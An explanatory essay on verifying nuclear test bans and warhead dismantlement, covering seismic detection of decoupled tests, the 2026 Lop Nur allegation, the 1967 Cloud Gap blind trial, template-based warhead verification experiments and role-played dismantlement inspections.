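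A cheater could get around the limit by also decoupling the hidden shot, but would then have to build a large, deep cavity in addition to running the mine. Big mines also attract attention. The Academies' seismologists searched 41,728 events from 2007 and 2008 for regions where events above magnitude 3.5 occurred only in daylight. They found six, all with large open pits visible on Google Earth. Each routine blast also gives analysts another record to compare with later blasts.

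Earthquakes are worse cover because a state would have to put the device in place, wait perhaps years for a large earthquake nearby, and then fire almost at once. Even then, analysts can separate the two signals by frequency, and arrays of seismometers can separate them by direction and speed. An older proposal was to time a series of explosions to resemble an earthquake. It dates from when analysts relied on waves of just two periods, about 1 second and 20 seconds, and it does not work against modern instruments, which record a broad range of periods.

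### What a cheater has to get right

The Academies' previous study, in 2002, covered mine masking only briefly. By 2012 they judged that seismic stations added over the decade had made the two most serious scenarios, decoupling and mine masking, easier to detect. They noted much less progress in computer models of decoupling or in experiments with chemical explosives. Their appendix therefore looks at evasion from the cheater's side and lists nine groups of problems that a state would have to solve.

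A country hiding a test in a large cavity would first need the right geology. Salt is the easiest material for making one, but North Korea has no known deposits, and the salt at the main Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites is not thick enough. Cavities left by old explosions would be of little use either. Eight of the Soviet ones could fully decouple a kiloton or more, but all are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, at known locations with very few earthquakes. Making a new cavity with a bomb takes a tightly packed explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the test to be hidden.

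Making a new cavity produces a lot of waste. Full decoupling of 5 kilotons in salt takes a sphere about 73 metres across. Dissolving that much salt takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water, or 1.4 million cubic metres, and the operators have to dispose of the resulting brine. They have to pump all of it out because an explosion in a brine-filled cavity is not decoupled, but emptying a large cavity can make it collapse. In hard rock, a cavity for one kiloton would produce around 170,000 tonnes of rubble.

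An evader would also have difficulty containing radioactive gas. A decoupled explosion doesn't melt the surrounding rock as a packed one does, so the methods testers developed for sealing ordinary tests are largely useless. Cracks in hard rock stay open, and xenon can escape through them. Kitov, who is more impressed by decoupling than the Academies are, agrees and thinks leaking gas would easily give away a test in hard rock, even if no seismometer detected it.

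The testers must also control the yield. If a new design explodes with more force than planned, the cavity will be too small and the decoupling factor may fall sharply, as it did at Azgir. Everyone involved in the mining, the weapon and the measurements has to keep the test secret, and satellites must not detect the ground sinking. The state may have to repeat all this several times to develop a usable weapon.

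The Academies' seismologists concluded that, for the countries that worried the United States, it was not credible to test at 1 to 10 kilotons and reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 100 through decoupling. Chemical explosions in hard rock have shown reductions by factors of about 20 to 40, but the seismologists thought a cautious cheater there should count on a factor of only 10 to 20 and keep tests below 500 tons.

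Having to meet several requirements is a strong barrier to cheating if a state could fail at each one. A state with an independent 90% chance of solving each of nine problems would solve them all only 39% of the time. But the appendix gives no probabilities, and the problems overlap, since a remote site with sound rock would ease several at once. The list also describes the average difficulty of evasion better than the worst case for verifiers, because a cheater chooses the site and the yield, and a state that wants a single small explosion can skip much of the list.

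Several specialists were more worried. As the National Research Council recounts, Turnbull and Leith argued that states could use large mined cavities for tests well above a kiloton, and others proposed elongated cavities, which are easier to dig than spheres. Kitov cites Soviet chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities that still reduced the seismic signal by factors of 5 to 10. The Academies replied that an elongated cavity has more wall area than a sphere of the same volume, and so exposes more cracks.

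Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had already hidden two tests in mines. The Academies found that 47 openly reporting stations had recorded one of them, a 2.1-kiloton explosion in 1972. A Norwegian array had recorded the other, a 0.3-kiloton explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, at magnitude 3.3. Both tests were therefore detected, but the 1979 case shows that a station can record a test long before outsiders recognise it as one. The *New York Times* reported that explosion in 1992, and seismologists published their analysis of the Norwegian signal the following year.

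### Detection today and the dispute over Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is already running. At the end of 2025, 45 of the planned 50 primary seismic stations were certified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty. In a statement of 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. By the formula above, 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 4.15 in a stable region and 3.75 in an active one.

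The detection threshold is far lower at well-studied places. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate of a few tons or less for known test sites. This is largely due to waveform cross-correlation, in which analysts use the recorded signal of an old event as a template and search new data for a match, even one buried in noise. According to *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016), templates from North Korea's past tests let the nearest stations detect almost any event there of magnitude 2 or higher. But the new event has to be close to the old one, within several kilometres for stations in the region and tens of kilometres for very distant ones. The method therefore works best at old test sites, and a cheater can make it less effective by testing somewhere new.

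These thresholds became a political issue on 6 February 2026, when US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless. The same day, the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, it added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.

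A US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the magnitude as 2.75, measured at a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away, and said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that independent experts did not immediately agree. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which are slower and move rock from side to side. This can indicate an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

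The magnitude of 2.75 fits either a nuclear test or a small earthquake. By the formulas above, it corresponds to a packed explosion of 20 to 50 tons. If China had fired the device in a hard-rock cavity with a decoupling factor of 10 to 20, the yield would have been between 200 tons and 1 kiloton, which fits the American account. The double signal is also ambiguous, since Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* explains that such pairs can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapse if they were exact, but locations for events this small are rough.

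Other public evidence has not resolved the allegation that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, but that area is only part of a large test site. Their claim that Lop Nur is suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake looks mistaken, since the Academies found no thick salt there and China's past tests took place in granite and other rock.

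Kitov searched three days of network data with cross-correlation and found 30 events in the wider region, compared with one in the reviewed catalogue. Most occurred at times of day that suggest mining, and Kitov does not identify any as a suspected test. An analyst would still need to check these automatic detections. The results show how many events go unlisted below about magnitude 4, where the region's catalogue is incomplete.

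The disagreement is partly about how useful such small tests are. Liang, summarising the Academies' 2012 study, reports that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while explosions between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs. Sources also disagree about what counts as a banned test. Liang writes that the negotiating states all understood the treaty to prohibit any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez say that no agreed definition exists and that the line is technically hard to draw. No seismic network can enforce a limit of zero, so a state could break the rule at the lowest yields without producing a noticeable signal.

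On-site inspectors could look for radioactive gas and other traces, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the states that must ratify it first have not done so. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China amid doubts about China's compliance (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026).

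On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The data should help fill the gap in experiments that the Academies criticized in 2012. But researchers still don't know exactly how to convert a decoupling factor measured with chemical explosives into one for a nuclear device, and they have no fully decoupled nuclear test in hard rock to check the conversion against.

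## Blind trials with real and fake weapons

Outsiders may never settle the dispute over Lop Nur, because they cannot find out for certain what happened there. In a blind trial, the organisers know which weapons are real, so they can count the inspectors' mistakes.

The United States ran such a trial with real nuclear weapons in 1967. It culminated Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) set up in 1963 to test whether disarmament measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The United States had offered to destroy nuclear weapons and move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Officials wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real, and what secrets the inspectors would learn in the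 process.

### Field Test 34

The trial, called Field Test 34, used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. The declassified final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes four identical batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes. The batches went through four working plants that took weapons apart, recovered the uranium and plutonium, and disposed of the rest.

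The 26 inspectors were nearly all serving military officers. They formed two groups, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four. Each group inspected two batches. Their ten days of training included a refresher on American weapon design, which a Soviet inspector would not have had. They had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

The teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before. The last column of the table shows the number of classified facts exposed during the whole exercise, including plant tours and the disposal of parts.

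| Level | What inspectors could do | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Measure and examine the outside | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| A2 | Look through open access doors, use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| A3 | Take photographs, use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

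At the lowest level, the inspectors were right 48% of the time. They would have done better by calling everything real, which would have been right for ten of the 18 objects, or 56%. They called 15% of the real weapons fake but only 3% of the fakes, so a verdict of "fake" was, if anything, a sign that the weapon was real. ACDA attributed some of these false alarms to guesswork.

X-rays cut the false alarm rate to 5%, which is still high for a treaty. Almost half the objects in the trial were fakes, and a real host would probably include far fewer. If ten weapons in 1,000 were fake, inspectors with these error rates would catch about six of them and wrongly accuse the host over about 50 real ones.

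Team size made no significant difference. Scores on a batch ranged from seven to 17 out of 18.

The detection rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers built. There were four kinds, and three of them had planned flaws:

- a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium in the wrong place and a bare interior, which inspectors were supposed to notice at level A2
- an artillery shell containing a little uranium, which a gamma spectrometer should have exposed at A3
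- a thermonuclear bomb with steel ballast in place of its second stage, which should have shown up on X-ray plates at A4
- a training version of the Hawk missile's warhead, fitted with a mock nuclear device and meant to pass at every level

The plan was for inspectors to catch none of the fakes at A1, 25% at A2, 50% at A3 and 75% at A4. They caught more than planned at A2 and fewer at A4. The Hawk mattered most, because a host who knew how hard it was to detect would have sent only Hawks. If the inspectors never caught a Hawk, their 62% detection rate with X-rays means they caught 83% of the other three kinds of fake.

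In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written a month after the trial, U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff told the commissioners that inspectors with X-ray access did not always identify real and fake weapons correctly. The staff saw no way to be sure that a weapon was real except by firing it, which they considered neither acceptable nor sensible.

More expert inspectors might not have done much better. After the trial, five three-man teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same nine types of object on paper. Using the X-ray information, they caught 58% of the fakes, a slightly smaller share than the officers had. ACDA then gave them the information that inspectors would get from watching the whole disassembly and taking measurements and samples. All the teams then identified every object correctly, although some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force,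 because an invisible error in a critical dimension could reduce the yield. Paper exercises are in some ways easier than inspections and in others harder, but the results suggest that inspectors' access mattered more than their expertise.

### The price in secrets

Inspecting the weapons themselves exposed 2 classified items at A1, 4 at A2, 6 at A3 and 58 at A4. Open doors and Geiger counters seem to offer a good trade-off between detection and secrecy, since they raised the share of fakes caught from 3% to 40% and exposed only two more items. X-rays raised the share from 53% to 62% but exposed 52 more items.

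U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff thought that even a Geiger counter revealed extremely sensitive design information, especially about some of the thermonuclear weapons. ACDA asked a panel of anonymous specialists to score what a foreign government would gain at each level of access. Their average scores were 9, 18, 27 and 97 for the levels in the trial. Full access to disassembly, the only level that led to perfect identification, scored 445, more than four times as high as X-rays.

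Many of the leaks came from the plants. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of some plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, and analysts learned a secret from a tiny radioactive sample that one team picked up in a work area. ACDA estimated that a purpose-built facility, which could hide the tools and containers, would cut the number of exposed items from 34 to 1 at the lowest level of access. It estimated a drop only from 112 to 59 with X-rays, which would still show details of the weapon itself.

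The host could therefore protect almost everything by allowing an inspection that caught 3% of the fakes, or allow a convincing inspection that revealed the weapon's design. ACDA recommended the more limited inspection if the priority was protecting classified information, and full access if it was being reasonably certain.

The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted from the start that the trial was worthwhile. Officials had decided that, under the American proposal, it would not matter whether either side destroyed real weapons, as long as it handed over the agreed uranium and plutonium. The inspectors' main job would then be to check the material.

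### Cheating in the host's laboratory

Inspectors analysed samples of the recovered metal, or watched technicians do it, in laboratories that the host controlled. As part of the organisers' test, technicians secretly swapped chemicals and adjusted one instrument by remote control so that it showed about 2% too much uranium-235. They also heated a hidden filament coated with a different sample from the one the inspectors had just loaded.

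The inspectors detected 7 of 187 such deceptions, or about 4%. ACDA called this a substantial risk for the cheater. It would be if the risk stayed the same each time, since a host would have about an even chance of exposure after 18 attempts. But most detections resulted from faulty equipment or careless staff. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before.

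The organisers corrected these mistakes as they went, and the deceptions became more effective. The last team, three professional analysts from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, faced 12 deceptions and detected none. With only 12 deceptions, the calculation behind the 3/n rule allows a true detection rate as high as 22%. Still, this part of the trial came closest to a real adversary, because the cheaters could learn from failure. Specialists who reviewed the results thought that a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5% before skilled analysts would probably notice. ACDA concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

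Weighing could not reliably show whether fissile material was missing. The teams compared the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out of the plants. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms), which was only 3% of the weight of an average batch but about 93% of the weight of all the fissile material recovered from one. Nearly all of that material could therefore have been missing without the weighing revealing it.

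### Rocky Ridge

In June 2005, American and British specialists met at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for a blind measurement campaign called Rocky Ridge. The two countries can legally share nuclear weapon secrets, so everyone could see the raw data. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the teams measured classified and unclassified objects without knowing what they were, using radiation cameras, neutron detectors and a new type of scintillator (a material that flashes when radiation hits it). They discussed what the data implied about each object.

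The organisers then presented declarations of the kind a host might make under a treaty. For each one, the group agreed on whether the measurements were consistent with it, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. The organisers did not reveal what the objects were until afterwards.

Allowing the answer "cannot tell" was an improvement on Field Test 34, where "real" could mean that the inspectors had good evidence or that they had noticed nothing wrong. A treaty body would want to handle those cases differently, for instance by measuring again in the second. Agreeing on a joint verdict was a step backwards because it hides how often individual teams would have been wrong.

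According to the published account, each technique confirmed some attributes of the objects, but none confirmed everything in the declarations. The account doesn't give the number of objects, the number of false declarations, or how often the group was mistaken, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. It also mentions no object built to deceive. Rocky Ridge is therefore better evidence about what the instruments can measure than about whether a host could fool them.

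Two related campaigns had similar results. In 2003 the same partners made blind measurements of British objects in sealed containers, and several systems looked promising. In Idaho in 2010, they tried five techniques that fire radiation at an object and record the response. No technique correctly identified every object. The National Nuclear Security Administration concludes that combining techniques can give a very robust check, but warns that combining them may also reveal classified information.

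### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

After Cloud Gap, American officials considered secure and verifiable dismantlement a difficult, possibly insurmountable problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Some physicists have since tried to address it by comparing each warhead with a *template*, a warhead already known to be genuine, without recording the design of either.

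*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated one method at Princeton. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing anything else. Neutrons pass through the object and form bubbles in a row of detectors behind it, with fewer bubbles behind the parts that block more neutrons. Before the inspection, the host secretly adds bubbles to each detector to make up for the ones a genuine warhead would prevent. If the warhead is genuine, all the detectors finish with about the same total, and the inspector learns nothing else about it. If it isn't, the totals are uneven.

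A host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. Suppose that a host presents n objects, all fake except the template, and prepares matching detectors for each. The chance that the template gets its own detectors is 1/n. If it doesn't, at least one object and its detectors don't match, and the inspector misses this with a probability of at most β. The host's chance of escaping is then at most

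1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 10%, that is 19%. More rounds of testing lower it further. But β depends on the fake, and only experiments can show what β is for a good one.

The Princeton experiment used no nuclear material. The stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes, and the team tried four fakes: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube, one with a steel cube missing, and one with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Each test combined ten exposures of about four minutes. For the first three fakes, the chance that random noise would produce such uneven totals was less than one in a million billion. For the fake with the substituted aluminium cube, it was 1.3%, so an inspector would have caught it at a 5% false-alarm rate but not at 1%.

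*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) objects that the Princeton method in its original form can't tell weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Fast neutrons are largely insensitive to isotopes, and whether uranium is useful in a bomb depends on its isotopes.

Their own method, developed at MIT, uses high-energy photons. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own characteristic energies, so a warhead removes some of those photons from the beam. The rest hit a foil containing the same isotopes, which re-emits photons at those energies for the detectors to count. Only the host knows how thick the foil is, which makes it hard for the inspector to work out what is in the warhead from the counts.

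The MIT team used depleted uranium to represent a weapon and replaced it with lead to make a hoax. They matched the mass of lead in the beam to the mass of uranium to within 1%, so an ordinary X-ray image would probably have missed the change. Three tests with all the uranium replaced differed from the template by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, a measure of how large a difference is compared with random error. Replacing half the uranium gave 4.6, and measuring the genuine object again gave 1.7. An alarm threshold of 3 would have sorted all five correctly, but a threshold of 5, which the team suggests for avoiding false accusations, would have passed the half-lead hoax.

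Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes of interest give weaker signals, so the same equipment would need far longer. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could detect a lead hoax in one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle. The hardest plutonium design would take about five hours, so their conclusion that such a facility could finish in under an hour applies only to the easier designs.

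These experiments tested detection much more thoroughly than secrecy. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector might be able to estimate how much of an isotope a warhead contains by combining several signals. They propose hiding this amount with extra plates of warhead material, but they left the plates out of the experiment to get a stronger signal.

MIT researchers have since moved to lower-energy neutrons, which different isotopes also absorb differently. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that this approach responds to isotopes and shape together. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a related protocol in 2025 that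 uses deep learning.

Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier from about 500 simple electrical parts, each large enough for both sides to check. It counts neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and discards everything else. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window but not in the other, so the ratio of the two counts shows how much of it is in the beam. The team compared highly enriched uranium with a single hoax made of depleted uranium. The ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations, and repeat measurements of the genuine material agreed closely.

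This was an easy hoax to catch because the two materials are at opposite extremes of enrichment. At the same precision, a fake half as different from the real material would have stood out by only about three standard deviations. The neutron source was also unstable. Count rates varied by more than 15% in a single day, and the headline result uses only the two days without this problem. Leaving out bad data is reasonable in a demonstration, but the parties to a treaty would need to agree beforehand on what counts as bad data, or either side could throw out results it disliked.

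### Who chooses the fakes

In the Princeton and MIT experiments, the researchers chose and built the hoaxes themselves, and none of the three papers that report hoax results describes its test as blind. The hoaxes also left gaps, because a host could change the isotopes, the shape, or both. The Princeton team changed the arrangement and the metals but not the isotopes. Vavrek's and Kowitt's teams changed the materials but never tried the right isotopes in the wrong shape, such as slabs of plutonium in place of a machined shell.

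*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), a simulation study of the neutron method, argues that the only fake warheads that matter are those worth manufacturing. This sensibly narrows the search, because a host gains little from a fake that uses as much plutonium as a real warhead and costs more to build. But someone still has to work out which fakes are worth manufacturing, and a state would put far more effort into this than a detector's developers do.

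The 32 fakes in Field Test 34 came in only four designs. Even if inspectors had identified every fake, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for a new design would have been 53%, assuming the four designs were a random sample of what a host might build.

In a stronger trial, a separate team would build the fakes, see the inspection procedure, and improve its designs after each round. Vavrek and colleagues want the national weapons laboratories to assess any method before a treaty relies on it, partly because universities can't experiment with classified designs. Those laboratories could also supply the team that builds the fakes. Under similar conditions, the deceptions in the 1967 assays improved within a few weeks, and the inspectors' detection rate fell to zero.

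## Role-played inspections of warhead dismantlement

An inspector who is sure that a container holds a real warhead still has to track the warhead through the plant while the host's staff take it apart. The host could hold back some plutonium behind a closed door, swap one container for another or open a seal overnight. Since 2002, several governments have rehearsed this part of an inspection, with officials and scientists playing the inspectors and the hosts. None of the accounts used for the table below describes a host team that was told to cheat.

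| Exercise | Host and inspectors | Object | Host's instructions or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burghfield, 2002 | UK, US | None (plant visit) | Show that the plant matches its declared purpose, keep secrets |
| Pantex, 2006 | US, UK | None (plant visit) | Give visitors enough access to plan a monitoring system |
| Norway, 2008–09 | Norway, UK | Cobalt-60 source | Collaborate, keep secrets |
| Burghfield, 2008 | UK, US | Two types of warhead | Give confidence in the declaration |
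| Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2010 | UK, Norway | Container for an imaginary bomb | Put security first |
| Burghfield, 2010–11 | UK, US | Mock-up with real fissile material | Carry out an agreed dismantlement |
| LETTERPRESS, 2017 | Four-nation exercise | Retired British bomb casings | Give players experience, develop procedures |
| NuDiVe, 2022 | Multinational teams | Barium and californium | Demonstrate commitment to the treaty |

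### Torland and Luvania

The UK-Norway Initiative invented two countries for its exercises. Torland had ten Odin-class nuclear bombs, and it invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. Reversing their real positions was one of several precautions against spreading weapon secrets, according to a working paper the two countries submitted in 2010. As further precautions, the teams met in Norway and used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The British inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in December 2008 to agree on procedures, and returned in June 2009 for the inspection.

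The inspectors' main task was to keep track of one radioactive object for several days. They first swept the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors to rule out hidden sources, and put seals on the inside of the rooms. They then checked every person and container going in or out, except for sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the bomb or its parts. They checked those with an information barrier, which showed a green light if it detected the declared material. The light was green all four times they used it.

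Torland, the host, controlled almost everything the inspectors used. Its staff took away their phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads, and made all the measurements while the inspectors watched. Torland also supplied the equipment, which the inspectors did not authenticate. The inspectors did, however, make each of the host's seals unique by adding glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern. They photographed each pattern, then switched between old and new photographs on their own computer to spot any change.

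The inspectors reported high confidence that the bomb had gone through the declared process. Both teams believed they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Torland had covered the tools its workers needed for the dismantlement, and the inspectors couldn't seal these tools. A cover could have hidden a shielded box for smuggling material out. Torland's own security was imperfect too, because the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

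The teams later identified several points at which Torland might have diverted material or spoofed a measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom question whether a host would take such a risk, since it could not have foreseen these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. This argument is reasonable for an opportunist but less convincing for a government that owns the building, since it can create opportunities by deciding where to hang covers and which doors to use. The paper also warns that, given enough time, a host with the resources of a state could exploit any weakness in the seals.

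The inspectors also had no way to confirm that Odin was a bomb. The information barrier could show that the declared material was present, but many objects contain radioactive material. Specialists call this the *initialisation problem*. A perfect chain of custody shows that whatever entered the process came out at the end, but not that it was a weapon. The template methods from Princeton and MIT share this problem, because somebody must first establish that the template is genuine.

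### A host that put security first

The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, so the planners moved the next exercise to one of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment sites. Britain took over the role of Torland, which was now cast as inexperienced with inspections. The planners replaced the collaborative instructions of 2008 and 2009 with the security-first ones. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* explains that they expected confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave unsatisfied.

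Torland refused to hand over maps, allow GPS readings or discuss how it transported weapons. It let in four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but Torland counted all their time in the building, much of which they spent changing into protective clothing. Inside, they had to keep to marked walkways, and only one of them could approach the container, to check the seals.

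The Norwegian team also couldn't judge whether the seals and the planned radiation detector would work on the container, because Torland would not describe how it had built it. The team wondered whether Torland could spoof the measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the team did not develop a suitable inspection strategy.

The two sides partly solved the problem of relying on the host's equipment. Torland presented a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took the first set away and pulled it apart to look for tampering. Torland carried the second set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched it, until Torland's staff put the seals on the container.

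A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose Torland offers 20 seals, and the inspectors destroy five and use another five. If they always recognise a doctored seal when they take it apart, Torland's best plan is to doctor two. Even then, it has only a 32% chance of getting at least one onto the container without the inspectors destroying the other, so cheating is very risky. But in the exercise, both sides lost sight of the seals at points between selection and use. A host that could swap seals during such a gap could get doctored ones onto the container regardless of which seals the inspectors selected.

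The inspectors completed their visit but had little confidence in what they had learned. The planners concluded that a proactive, cooperative host helps an inspection succeed and raises confidence in it. This is true to the extent that a helpful host provides more evidence. A pleasant manner should raise confidence much less, because a cheating host also has reason to be pleasant. If 90% of honest hosts and 80% of cheating hosts are helpful, helpfulness alone should raise an inspector's belief that the host is honest only from 50% to 53%.

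The two exercises can also be compared only roughly, because the host's attitude was one of several differences between them. In 2009 the inspectors followed an object through a complete process, while in 2010 a different team made a short preliminary visit. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), an outside assessment of Britain's verification research, reports that the stricter 2010 exercise was a turning point for the Norwegians, who came to see that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were real.

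### Rehearsals in working weapons plants

Britain and the United States can share weapon secrets, so they held their exercises in real weapons plants. In 2002, Americans playing a foreign delegation visited Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads and takes them apart. The visitors were told to learn as much as they could and identify any errors the hosts made. This resembled a red-team test of the plant's secrecy, with the visitors as the attackers. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that they asked some searching questions and got no sensitive information. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a null result from a single visit.

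The Burghfield hosts let selected staff talk to the visitors. When Pantex, the American plant in Texas, hosted the return visit in 2006, it scripted its answers in advance. This made leaks less likely, but left the visitors wondering whether the people they met really worked there. The visitors had to work out how to monitor the removal of 200 weapon cores, which included looking for diversion routes and choosing places for equipment that would make cheating harder. The planners clearly had cheating in mind, but they only had the visitors plan against it.

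In 2008, the two countries practised chain of custody at Burghfield for a uranium-based warhead and a plutonium-based one. They pretended to have continuous video surveillance, and a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stood in for the information barrier. At times, the teams stepped out of their roles to agree on assumptions so the exercise could continue.

The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement exercise of 2010 and 2011 was more realistic. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how Britain, playing "Avalonia", and the United States, playing "Tachonia", negotiated the equipment and then the procedures for using it. After 18 months of preparation, the Americans went to Burghfield in November 2011 to monitor the dismantlement of a detailed mock-up warhead containing real fissile material and simulated explosives.

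The hosts could not let the inspectors watch the work, so the two sides enclosed it in a "room within a room". Tamper-indicating panels, seals and cameras formed a boundary around the workspace, and radiation detectors checked what crossed it. These measures gave the inspectors evidence if anyone took material out.

Dismantlement, which the National Nuclear Security Administration defines as separating a warhead's fissile material from its explosives, is difficult to confirm. Inspectors can fairly easily show that a container holds some fissile material, but the host may have kept some back. To show that all of it is there, they could measure it before and after dismantlement, but the technology for this is not fully developed. Or they could check that there is none anywhere else, which requires deciding how far to search and allowing for material that shielding might hide. A sealed inner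 room makes the area small enough to search.

*The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) reports general agreement that the approach was effective, although the individual technologies needed more work. The National Nuclear Security Administration mentions no attempt to carry material across the boundary, so "effective" is probably a judgement about how well the system ran. The exercise also revealed that one instrument's estimate of the minimum mass of plutonium in an object depended crucially on assumptions about that object. A host who knew the assumptions might be able to cheat by finding an object that violated them.

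### Who may check the equipment

Before the final visit, the two sides disagreed about authentication, the inspectors' check on the equipment. In Hauck and Russell's account, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the American inspectors did not expect to have to explain why they performed certain checks or recommended using or rejecting a piece of equipment. The British hosts expected an equal stake in the checks, partly because a mishandled check could lead the inspectors to wrongly refuse to verify the dismantlement.

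The inspectors found the hosts' requests for explanations intrusive and controlling. When they rebuffed the requests, the hosts became less sure that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

Both positions are reasonable. An inspector who explains why a detector failed a check also shows the host what it would have to get past next time. But a host who hears no explanation can't tell a careful inspector from one looking for an excuse to find a violation. The inspectors can't learn much from the host's wish to be involved, because a host might want either to prevent a botched check or to influence the result. This dispute arose between close allies in an exercise with no reported cheating, and rivals would probably find it harder to settle.

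*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a set of Los Alamos slides by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, starts from the requirement that both parties must trust the same system. The two governments have tried to meet it by designing equipment together. A workshop in 2014 increased support for this approach, and they began work on a joint radiation portal that the host could certify and the inspectors could authenticate. Joint design should reduce arguments about what a device is meant to do. But someone still has to check that the device in the plant matches the design, and the two sides could disagree about that check too.

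### Separating trust from confidence

The UK-Norway exercises left their organisers unsure what inspectors meant by "high confidence". King's College London studied this question in the student exercises that began in 2013. Plant says these exercises used facilities at a Norwegian research reactor site in Kjeller.

The researchers defined *confidence* as what a party knows to be true from the evidence, and *trust* as what it believes to be true because it expects the other side to mean well. A government may trust its treaty partner completely but have almost no ability to notice if the partner changes course, or it may trust the partner very little but be sure of catching any violation. Norway and the United Kingdom argue that verifying dismantlement has to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust.

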